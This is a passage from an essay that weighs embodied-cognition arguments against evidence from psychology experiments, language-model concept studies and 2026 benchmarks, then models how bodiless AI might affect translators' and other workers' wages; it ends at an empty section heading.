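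If embodied cognition theories are right, eyes, legs and hands may well be parts of the human mind. It doesn't follow that every mind has such parts, just as pedals are part of a bicycle but not of every vehicle. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* treats enaction as a source of ideas for AI research. It examines how well different approaches to AI fit four of these ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy and embodiment.

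*Enaction for QBists* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that an AI without a body cannot perceive, think or understand. The paper is about enaction and QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics centred on the agent who makes a measurement. It defines cognition as the behaviour by which a whole living body deals with its environment to stay alive. Adding motors to an AI would not help, because the paper does not count a robot as having a body. It argues that a real body continually makes itself (a human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day) and therefore cares what happens to it.

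The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the definition of cognition. If only living bodies can have cognition, then a language model has none, however well it translates. Enactivists would say that they chose the definition because it explains minds better than its rivals do, and perhaps it does. Still, adopting it would give no new reason to expect mistakes in the furniture catalogue. The definition would also not rule out cognition in a machine that maintained itself, if engineers ever built one.

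The editorial *Imagination, cognition, and the arts* makes the same inference. It concludes that machines cannot imagine things as living beings do and that the term "artificial intelligence" is itself problematic, since there can be no intelligence "without a *heart*". It too bases these conclusions on the enactive perspective, which it openly assumes.

### From human minds to all minds

According to Zurkic, the philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson, with their co-authors Muñoz and Bernácer, argue in *Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence* that language models cannot replicate the biological foundation of human intelligence and, without a body, will never achieve general intelligence. Zurkic adds that a brain loses its function outside a body, so a perfectly functioning brain in a vat is a fantasy.

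He may be right about brains, which evolved to run bodies, but a language model is not a brain removed from its body. The argument also needs to show that no other foundation would work, not just that AI can't replicate the biological foundation of human intelligence. A pocket calculator does arithmetic correctly without replicating the biology humans use for it.

Noë would deny that the calculator does sums at all. In *Rage against the machine*, he writes that computers don't write or play and "don't even compute", and that people do these things using computers. Yet he also says that the new AI is reshaping how people work in the arts, the sciences, industry and warfare. His use of "do" may be defensible, but it won't reassure people who work in an industry, because a machine can still transform that industry without doing anything in his sense.

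Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make a more cautious claim. They think that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, required language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They attribute the current limitations of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. A difficulty with any such list is that everyone who has composed a symphony had a body, parents and a childhood, and we can't tell from this alone which of them were necessary.

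Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, acknowledges that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so researchers have a sample of one. He still includes embodiment among 23 things he thinks general intelligence requires. He knows that companies and laboratories now train models to control robots, but objects that these models learn most of their concepts from internet text and images before they learn to move, whereas infants learn to move first.

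Even so, Bakshi judges that the evidence doesn't support the strong claim that nothing without a body could be generally intelligent. He defends the moderate claim that a body provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. This makes it hard to justify including embodiment on his list of requirements, because he says he includes only what any general intelligence would need, human or not. To justify it, he would have to identify a substantial class of tasks that no bodiless system could learn. Physical tasks such as plumbing are the obvious candidates, but a system that did everything except physical work would still be a formidable rival to humans.

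The philosopher David Chalmers opposes the strong claim more directly. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), he argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without any senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in a void who has no sensations but is still aware that he exists. If a pure thinker is possible, a system's lack of senses isn't enough to show that it cannot think.

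Someone who believes that all concepts come from the senses will reply that the floating man would have no concepts to think with. Mathematics is probably the best counterexample, since it is hard to say what sense a creature would need to understand that there is no largest number. But even if Chalmers is right that a being without senses could think, it doesn't follow that any language model does.

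### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan start from five established definitions of intelligence. The psychologist David Wechsler, for example, defined it as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Ma and Narayanan argue that any agent would satisfy all five definitions if it had motivation, could predict, understood causes and could learn from experience. They then argue that none of these four properties requires a body, although all except prediction require grounding.

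Ma and Narayanan define motivation as having a goal and being able to measure progress towards it. A program that only predicts text can estimate which words are likely to follow others, but no outcome is better than another for it. Something outside the symbols has to rank the outcomes. For example, an agent instructed to make money could use its bank balance. Ma and Narayanan know that some scientists trace all motivation to survival, but they regard survival as just a long and difficult goal, and think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could replace it. Enactivists would object that a creature has goals only because it must keep itself alive.

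Prediction is the easiest of the four. Language models predict human writing well enough to pass the Turing test, and Ma and Narayanan conclude that a system can do this without a body or even grounding.

Understanding causes requires interaction. Someone who only watches a street will notice that umbrellas and wet pavements occur together. To find out whether umbrellas make pavements wet, she can open one on a dry day. A software agent can run the same kind of experiment by changing one line of a program and seeing whether the program still works. The agent's environment has to follow consistent rules but doesn't have to be physical. Bakshi points out that grounding alone would not be enough, since a system might connect every symbol to the right thing and still learn only which things occur together. He also reports that current models remain weak at reasoning about what would have happened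 if something had been different.

To learn from experience, an agent must be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones and get more of the good ones. Programs without bodies have learned chess and Go by trial and error and now play better than any human. This is the most convincing part of the argument because engineers have built these programs. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and few tasks outside games have either.

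The definition of intelligence settles the matter in advance to some extent. All five definitions describe what an agent can do or learn to do, and none mentions a body or staying alive. Someone who starts from them will never conclude that a highly capable agent lacks intelligence because it isn't alive. *Enaction for QBists* starts from a definition that makes that conclusion unavoidable. Ma and Narayanan concede that different definitions could have led to different conclusions.

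Their definition still leaves open whether programs can learn anything difficult without moving around in the physical world. The chess and Go programs are evidence that they can, whatever one means by "intelligence".

The argument also has a gap, because Ma and Narayanan show, at best, that a bodiless agent could have any one of the four properties, and then conclude that it could have all of them together. Properties that are possible separately may not be possible together. There is no obvious reason why these four should exclude each other, and AI agents already combine several of them to some degree. But the examples in the argument mostly come from separate systems, with language models showing prediction and game programs showing learning.

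The money-making agent described earlier is supposed to show how one system could have everything, but it is imaginary. It also manages without a body partly because a "cooperative human" transfers money, completes identity checks and gets it past the tests that keep bots off websites.

Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires an intuition for how physical things behave, though they accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire one. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because it is so hard to create a digital environment that is rich and consistent enough.

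### What a rival has to be able to do

A chess program can beat a grandmaster without hands, since anyone can move the pieces for it. It doesn't need to know what a game is or care about the result either, so it can win even if it understands nothing.

Matthias applies the same reasoning to work. During the Industrial Revolution, handloom weavers could have argued that no machine would reproduce hand-made cloth. They might have been right, but they lost their work anyway because machine-made cloth was good enough for most buyers. Matthias therefore rejects Zurkic's inference that we need not fear thinking machines if nobody can replicate the human mind. A program that translates well enough will take work from translators whether or not it resembles them.

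Farming is similar. Pothos and Widdows cite figures that show agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. Tractors contributed to this decline without understanding anything about crops. Pothos and Widdows think chatbots differ from earlier labour-saving machines because they seem to have abilities we consider central to human intelligence. But chatbots only need to perform as if they had these abilities for this difference to hold.

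In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that language models' performance shows they already have human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their argument that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The comparison is debatable, since a good exam answer may be stronger evidence of intelligence in a student than in a model trained on thousands of similar answers.

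A defender of embodied cognition can reply that performance without understanding is fragile, just as someone who has memorised the answers to a test does well only until the questions change. If only a body can provide real understanding, systems without bodies will keep failing in unfamiliar situations, and people will keep the jobs in which such situations are common.

Bakshi cites some evidence that AI models' abilities are fragile. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that models that pass tests on the definition of a concept can still have an incoherent grasp of it, which they called Potemkin understanding. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that further training by trial and error substantially improves models on the kinds of task they practise, but that the gains often disappear on other kinds.

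Neither finding shows that the lack of a body caused the failures. Poor training might explain them equally well, and robots' skills are fragile too, even though robots have bodies. Bakshi himself notes that robots trained in simulation transfer their skills only imperfectly to the real world, even when engineers vary the simulation to prepare them.

Bakshi predicts that no single advance in AI design will produce proportional gains, within one generation of models, both on tasks that depend on a body and on reasoning tasks that don't. One model that improved equally on both, without special training for either, would refute him. This tests whether the two kinds of ability develop separately, not whether reasoning requires a body. If reasoning kept improving while physical skill lagged behind, his prediction would be correct, yet the result would suggest that reasoning doesn't depend much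 on a body.

A more direct test would compare two systems with the same design, computing power and amount of training data. One would learn partly by moving and handling things, and the other only from text, images and software. Researchers would give both unfamiliar physical problems, along with unfamiliar problems in fields such as translation, law and accounting. If understanding depends on a body, the system with physical experience should also do better on non-physical problems, such as interpreting an unusual contract. If it does better only on physical tasks such as stacking boxes, that would suggest the benefits of a body are limited to those tasks.

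If the system with physical experience did cope better with the contract, that would be important evidence for embodied cognition, but the effect on competition would still depend on how often unfamiliar cases come up and how much mistakes cost. Most sofas in this year's catalogue resemble last year's, and the owner can pay somebody to check the descriptions of the few that don't. A bank might also let a program decide on loans even though it handles unusual applicants badly. Those applicants would be worse off because the program lacks understanding, but it would still have replaced the loan officer in making the decision.

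## What does the evidence show about thinking with little or no body?

Psychologists can't study a person without a body, so they look for signs that the body takes part in ordinary thinking, or study people born without a limb or a sense. Language models are a more extreme case, but they differ from people in so many other ways that we can't simply attribute their failures to the lack of a body.

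### Sentences about movement

In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported the action-sentence compatibility effect, which became well-known evidence for embodied cognition. Volunteers judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body to press a button. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes one away. People answered faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the pen. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, just under 9% of the average response time of about 1.8 seconds. The usual explanation is that understanding the sentence involves rehearsing the movement, which makes it quicker to move the hand in the same direction.

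Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, describe a much larger test in 18 laboratories. The team, which included both Glenberg and Kaschak, published its plan in advance, including a rule that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to be of theoretical interest. Participants heard each sentence through headphones while holding down a central key, and a coloured square showed them which way to move if the sentence made sense. After exclusions, the team had data from 1,278 people.

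None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. Native English speakers took an average of about 1,935 milliseconds to lift their finger, whether or not the directions matched.

Some researchers think this average hides opposite effects in different people. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, notes that participants in almost every laboratory fell into two clusters, one showing the effect and the other its reverse. It also notes that the procedure was complicated, since people had to decide on each trial both whether to respond and in which direction. This complexity may be why the effect disappeared. But if the clusters are real, the theory has to explain why rehearsing a movement would help some people and hinder others by a similar amount.

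The effect would be hard to interpret even if it were reliable. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that people might be reacting to the last words they read, such as "to you", rather than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

Morey and colleagues warn against taking their result as a refutation of embodied cognition. Other kinds of experiment suggest that movement plays a role in understanding language, and brain scans show activity in motor areas when people read about actions. Their caution is fair, but activity during a task doesn't show that the task depends on it. People tap their feet to music, for example, but don't need their feet to hear it. To find out whether some kind of understanding requires a part of the body, researchers have to test people who lack that part.

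### People born without typical arms or hands

According to motor simulation theories, we recognise what other people are doing by unconsciously imitating their movements. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains how studying people born without arms can test this. If recognising a hand movement requires imitating it, they should be worse than other people at recognising hand movements. If they do equally well, imitation isn't necessary for recognising them.

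Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five such people and concluded that they didn't need motor simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) partly revised this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, after adding three people and comparing all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs.

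In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants first saw a very short clip of each action, which got slightly longer at each step until they could name the action. The people born without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, and the comparison group needed 4.7. So the people born without typical arms were at least as good at recognising the actions, even though most of them had never been able to perform these actions in the usual way.

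The second experiment made the actions much harder to see by showing participants only 12 moving dots that marked an actor's main joints. Out of 20 arm actions, the comparison group recognised a median of 14, and the people born without typical arms only 10. With actions that don't depend on the arms, such as walking backwards, they did about as well as the comparison group (a median of 18 against 17). One woman who lacked typical legs as well as arms had trouble with both kinds. When the same arm actions were shown in ordinary video, nearly everyone recognised nearly all of them, so the actions were not too obscure to recognise.

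The new conclusion is that people recognise familiar actions by sight, and that rehearsing a movement helps when the view is poor. This seems to me to fit the numbers, but the group was small and mixed.

Three of the eight had no arms, while one had typical hands attached a few centimetres below her shoulders and could presumably make many finger movements.

People who have never had arms might also compensate by becoming unusually good at watching. Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt that this explains the result, because some people who lose the ability to move later in life can still recognise actions. They cite a patient, J.R., whose brain areas for controlling movement wasted away. Over three years he found it increasingly hard to perform actions, but he recognised them as quickly and accurately as other people did.

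Studies of faces give a similar result. Engel's hope, described earlier, relied on the idea that we understand people by copying their expressions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis, who cannot copy a smile or a frown, still recognise expressions efficiently. Copying may still help other people recognise expressions, but it can't be the only way to do it.

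These studies show that people can perform particular tasks without a particular part of the body. They don't show that someone could do so without a body at all, since all the participants had eyes, other muscles and a lifetime of living among people.

### What blind people know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might believe that "yellow" was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people can learn about the look of things without seeing them. They asked 20 adults blind from birth and a comparison group of sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

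The researchers then measured how closely the two groups' piles agreed, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made separate piles for white, pink, black and grey animals, while blind people's piles showed no such pattern.

This would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance by memorising descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three features to put into words. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped roughly like birds, but knowing that a polar bear is a bear doesn't help anyone infer that it is white.

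Blind people lack some details even where they largely agree with sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups in the animal study judged elephants to be larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

Blind people understand a good deal about how colour works. A later experiment, reported in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021; summarised by the National Eye Institute, 2021), found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age share sighted people's intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

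No other sense detects colour, so blind people must learn about it through language and reasoning. This makes them the closest human comparison to a language model, although they still have a body and their other senses, including touch and hearing.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of the language model GPT-4 to guess how many colours 60 objects would have. Half the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy tale book, and half don't, such as an instruction manual. All three gave more colours to the first kind. Individual sighted people's answers had a mean correlation of 0.72 with the average answers of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for blind people. The model's correlation with each group was about 0.5.

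The explanations differed more. A sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind person reasoned that such books are for children, and that colours grab children's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", a way of talking it had presumably picked up from people who had seen manuals.

### How closely models' concepts match ours

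The largest comparison of this kind, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers about 4,442 words. It used two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. The ratings covered features such as how exciting each word is, how easily it calls up a mental picture, how much people experience the thing by smell, and how much they use their hands or torso when dealing with it. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google, and ran each model four times.

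The first of three measures of agreement was whether, for each feature, a model ranked the words in roughly the same order as people did. Most correlations for non-sensory features were above 0.5, and those for sensory and motor features were significantly lower.

People also disagree with each other about how exciting a word is, so a model shouldn't have to match everyone perfectly. The second measure compared each run of a model with individual people to test whether they agreed less than two people typically do. The table gives the number of features on which the researchers found no evidence of lower agreement.

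| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as excitement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The third measure was how similar words are to each other when several features are considered together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance also count. The researchers used each model's and each person's ratings to calculate the distance between every pair of words, then compared the patterns. The models again matched people best on non-sensory features. The OpenAI models matched people slightly less well on sensory features and much less well on motor features, while the Google models matched much less well on both.

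Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on features related to vision and touch. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggested that a system might need only some of the human senses to form human-like concepts. This is plausible, but GPT-4 was also newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, so training on images may not fully explain why it did better. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 should count as a model trained on images. Xu and colleagues classify it that way, while Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text.

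Embodied cognition theories would predict the gap in motor features. The gap may also exist because people seldom write about how much they use their torso when they handle flowers. If so, a little more information of the right kind might close much of the gap without giving the model a body.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on people's sensory and motor ratings of words, then tested it on other words. Its agreement with people on how words relate rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised its agreement with people on English words, from 0.19 to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's agreement on motor features rose too, from 0.11 to 0.35.

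The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict these ratings without a body. It's less clear that the model came to understand smell or movement any better, because training on similar information as questions and answers did little to improve performance on the rating task. The study also gives some reason to doubt that pictures help. GPT-4o-mini can take in images, but before the extra training its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, the worst of all 11 features.

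Newer and larger models still differ from people, and not only on smells and movements. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological experiments on 21 models, in which participants list the properties of a concept. When people do this for abstract nouns, they often mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The study found a large and consistent gap between people and models in how they ground abstract concepts. The good results for non-sensory features came from a different task, scoring a word for qualities such as excitement rather than saying what it brings to mind. The study also found features related to sensation, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. The models may therefore have some of the relevant information without using it as people do.

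### What bodiless systems achieved in 2026

None of these studies measures how well a system does a job. By 2026, bodiless systems were getting strong results on difficult problems.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in July 2025. The best system at the time solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't plausibly account for most of the improvement.

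Mathematics is probably where we would least expect a body to matter. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is more relevant to embodied cognition because it requires exploration. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things and seeing what changes. People can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above about 0.5%.

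*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. That score is the right one for comparing models, because the standard harness is the same for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of. The difference shows how much the surrounding software can matter, and a customer who wants a job done would presumably use whichever software worked best.

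The games test a kind of spatial reasoning, and a system with no limbs learned to play unfamiliar ones by acting in them. But squares on a flat grid have no weight and don't slip, so a high score is not evidence that a model can judge whether a stack of chairs will fall over.

The evaluation organisation METR tests AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software, and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In its January 2026 figures, METR put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

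METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with a sixteenfold increase. Even a reliable figure of 16 hours would mean that the model failed half the time on tasks of that length, which an employer might not accept.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a bodiless system can't solve hard or unfamiliar problems. They don't show that such a system understands anything as a person does, and the tests leave out most physical work.

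### Borrowed grounding

A defender of embodied cognition can accept all of this and reply that the models' success depends on human bodily experience. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, writes that a language model comes close to being the standard example of the symbol grounding problem. If its sentences still fit the world, the reason may be that the people who wrote its training text had burned their fingers, carried shopping and looked at bananas. On this view, the model's grounding comes from people, so its achievements are not evidence that intelligence can do without bodies.

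Much of this objection is probably true. The model that Wu and colleagues trained got better at rating smells and movements only because thousands of people who could smell and move had rated them first. GPT-4 could mention manuals it had "seen" because people had seen manuals. The objection also weakens any argument that uses the success of language models to show that a mind could develop without bodies anywhere in its history.

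It applies less well to systems that learn by trial and error, such as the chess and Go programs mentioned earlier, which can improve by playing against themselves. Astra also could not have found the rules of an unfamiliar game just by remembering someone's description of it, though it may well have learned from human writing how to explore one.

Even if every ability of every language model depends on text by people with bodies, this borrowed grounding shows only that somebody had to have a body. The argument from embodiment needs more, because it says that a competitor must have a body itself, or at least something that only its own body could provide. An apprentice may learn everything he knows from a master and then open a competing shop, and what she taught him may be the reason he can take her customers. Likewise, a model might have learned Spanish partly from the freelance translator's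 own published translations.

Blind people's knowledge of colour is borrowed in much the same sense. They learn about it from language that sighted people largely created, but nobody concludes from this that they can't compete with sighted people for jobs.

The objection is stronger if models need a steady supply of new text from people with bodies, because replacing those people would then eventually damage the models. Companies would have a reason to keep paying some people to observe and describe the world. This might limit how far AI systems can replace humanity as a whole, but it would protect few individuals. A model can keep using existing text, and one new description can serve every copy of the model. Companies also wouldn't have to buy new text from the people the model replaces.

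Knowledge borrowed from other people's writing doesn't cover what nobody has written down. Bakshi observes that an agent whose symbols have no connection to the shared world cannot be a witness. A model can summarise a thousand reports of road accidents, but it cannot testify about who went through the red light in this morning's accident without information from a person or instrument that was there.

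The same is true of a new sofa in a furniture shop. No text records how firm the seat is until somebody sits on it and writes a description, and the owner may have to pay an assistant to do so. A model can then translate the description into Spanish without ever having sat down, so the translator still loses the fee.

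## Do systems without bodies compete with people for work?

When a furniture shop owner uses a language model to translate her catalogue into Spanish, a translator loses a fee. Translators as a group might still gain, because customers order more translation when it gets cheaper.

A machine is a substitute for a worker if it reduces demand for that worker's labour, and a complement if it increases demand. The same program can be either, depending on how much more customers order when the price falls. Suppose a language model lets a translator finish twice as many pages in an hour, and competition halves the price of a page. If customers then order three times as many pages, translators will work 50% more hours in total. If they order only one and a half times as many, total hours will fall by a quarter.

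Early evidence suggests that AI substitutes for human translators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. On one online platform, writing jobs had fallen by 2% after four months, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. If ChatGPT caused these declines, it competed with people for work without having a body. Clients can quickly replace a freelancer with a program, so freelance markets probably react sooner than ordinary employment.

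### Comparative advantage

Even if machines became better than people at every task, people could still find paid work. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the principle that both parties gain when each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least. This applies to computers because their time is limited, so an hour spent on one job can't be spent on another.

Suppose a computer and the translator can both translate pages and answer customers' complaints, at these imaginary rates:

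| | Pages translated in an hour | Complaints answered in an hour | Pages given up for each complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Translator | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The computer is 25 times as fast as she is at translating and ten times as fast at answering complaints. But in the time it takes to answer one complaint, the computer could translate five pages, while she could translate only two. If she answers complaints and swaps each answer for three translated pages, an hour's work gets her six pages instead of the four she could have translated herself. The computer's owner also gains, because the computer translates six pages in exchange for two answers, and it could have translated ten in the time it would need to answer those complaints itself.

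This reasoning is sound, and it applies whether or not anyone has a body. But it doesn't guarantee the translator a decent wage. The computer could answer two complaints in six minutes, so nobody will pay more for an hour of her time than for six minutes of computer time. If the computer costs $100 an hour, she can earn at most $10 an hour. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that the price of using AI for a given task halves roughly every six months. At that rate, she could earn at most about 63 cents an hour after two years.

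Both sides would still benefit from the trade. Translated pages would have become cheaper at the same rate, so an hour of her work would still buy between four and ten of them. But her rent would not have fallen with the price of computing. Once she can no longer earn enough to live on, she needs a different kind of work or income that doesn't come from wages.

The example also leaves out the time needed to coordinate. If explaining the complaints to the translator and checking her answers takes more than six minutes of computer time, not involving her saves computer time. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin mention a common comparison in which advanced AI is to humans as humans are to ants. Some people argue that the AI would still benefit from trading with us because it would also have to choose between uses of its time. Humans face the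 same choice and hardly ever trade with ants, partly because we can't tell an ant what we want done. People can follow instructions, so the comparison is probably too gloomy.

If computers have far more valuable work to do than answering complaints, an hour of computer time might stay expensive, and the translator could then earn more.

### When physical work is scarce

A defender of the argument from embodiment could say that people will keep the tasks that require a body, and that these tasks will become more valuable as AI makes everything else cheap. The AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu modeled such an economy. They separate "intelligence" tasks, which someone can do remotely through a computer, from physical tasks, which include anything that requires a person to be there. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. They assume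 AI could eventually do all the intelligence tasks, but replacing people in physical tasks is much harder.

A simple case of their formula is

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

where Y is the economy's output, I is the amount of intellectual work and P is the amount of physical work. The economy needs both. A furniture shop that can write ten times as many product descriptions will not sell ten times as many sofas if it still has only two delivery drivers.

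When I and P are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises I to 10, output rises to only about 1.82. It can never pass 2 while P stays at 1, however much intellectual work AI does. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation".

Pay changes much more than output does. In a competitive market, pay tends towards the marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of work. In this formula, the marginal product is 0.5 × (Y/P)² for physical work and 0.5 × (Y/I)² for intellectual work, and both start at 0.5. When I rises to 10, the marginal product of physical work rises about 3.3-fold, to 1.65, while the marginal product of intellectual work falls about 30-fold, to 0.017. Physical work's share of all income rises from half to 91%.

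Few people would stay in office jobs at that rate. Suppose all the office workers move into physical jobs and do them as well as anyone else, which doubles P, while AI supplies the 10 units of intellectual work. Suppose robots later add 8 units of physical work, and AI and robots then keep growing until I and P both reach 100.

| | I | P | Output | Pay per unit of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
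| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI raises I | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
| Office workers move | 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.39 |
| Robots raise P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI and robots keep growing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

Once AI has taken all the office work, people move into physical jobs. The added competition lowers pay there from 1.65 to 1.39, but everyone still earns nearly three times what anyone did at the start.

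This favorable result assumes that people who move into physical jobs need no tools, but a delivery driver, for example, needs a van. Suppose physical output depends on workers and tools in the same way that total output depends on I and P, and the stock of tools stays fixed. Initially, physical workers would earn 0.25, because half of what physical work brings in goes to the owners of the tools, and office workers would earn 0.5. After AI replaces the office workers and they move into physical jobs, everyone earns about 0.35. The original physical workers earn 38% more, the former office workers earn 31% less, and average pay falls by about 8%. If the stock of tools also doubled, pay would rise to 0.69. Kording and Marinescu likewise find that more physical capital raises wages, and they suggest encouraging investment in it.

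In the version without tools, robots bring pay back down to 0.5, where it started. People's total income is the same as before, but the economy is ten times as large, so their share of income has fallen from 100% to 10%. When I and P reach 100, people's share is 1%. Scarce physical work protects wages only until robots arrive, however long that takes. People in this example don't end up poorer than they began, but the formula has only one product, so it can't show what would happen if machines made land or electricity more expensive.

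In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages rise as AI takes over intellectual tasks and later fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. According to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu expects that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks. I would not rely much on that figure, because Kording and Marinescu chose some of the numbers in the simulation, including the importance of physical work in the economy, to illustrate a rise and fall. Wages eventually drop steeply when physical work has a weight of 0.2, but rise throughout when the weight is 0.35. The main simulation also keeps the amount of AI fixed. If that amount doubles every six months instead, wages rise and then level off.

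It is also uncertain how well intellectual work can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. If most pupils learned as much from a recorded lesson as from a teacher in the room, the two kinds of work would be closer substitutes than they assumed, and wages would fall further as automation neared completion.

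In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence makes it possible to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated". Machines could do this work, but computing power has more important uses.

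In Restrepo's model, wages tend towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, the same limit the translator faced. Labour's share of income tends towards zero, as in the example with robots. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, stress that these predictions are for a world with abundant computing power.

Restrepo's conclusions are compatible with Kording and Marinescu's because they describe different situations. In Kording and Marinescu's model, physical work protects wages because people are still hard to replace in it. Restrepo's model describes a situation where people are no longer hard to replace in physical work, so it stops protecting their wages.

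New kinds of work might also appear. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, which is a good reason not to judge the future by present jobs. But people got those new jobs because no machine could do them, and a sufficiently general AI could do many new jobs as soon as they appeared.

### Employment since ChatGPT

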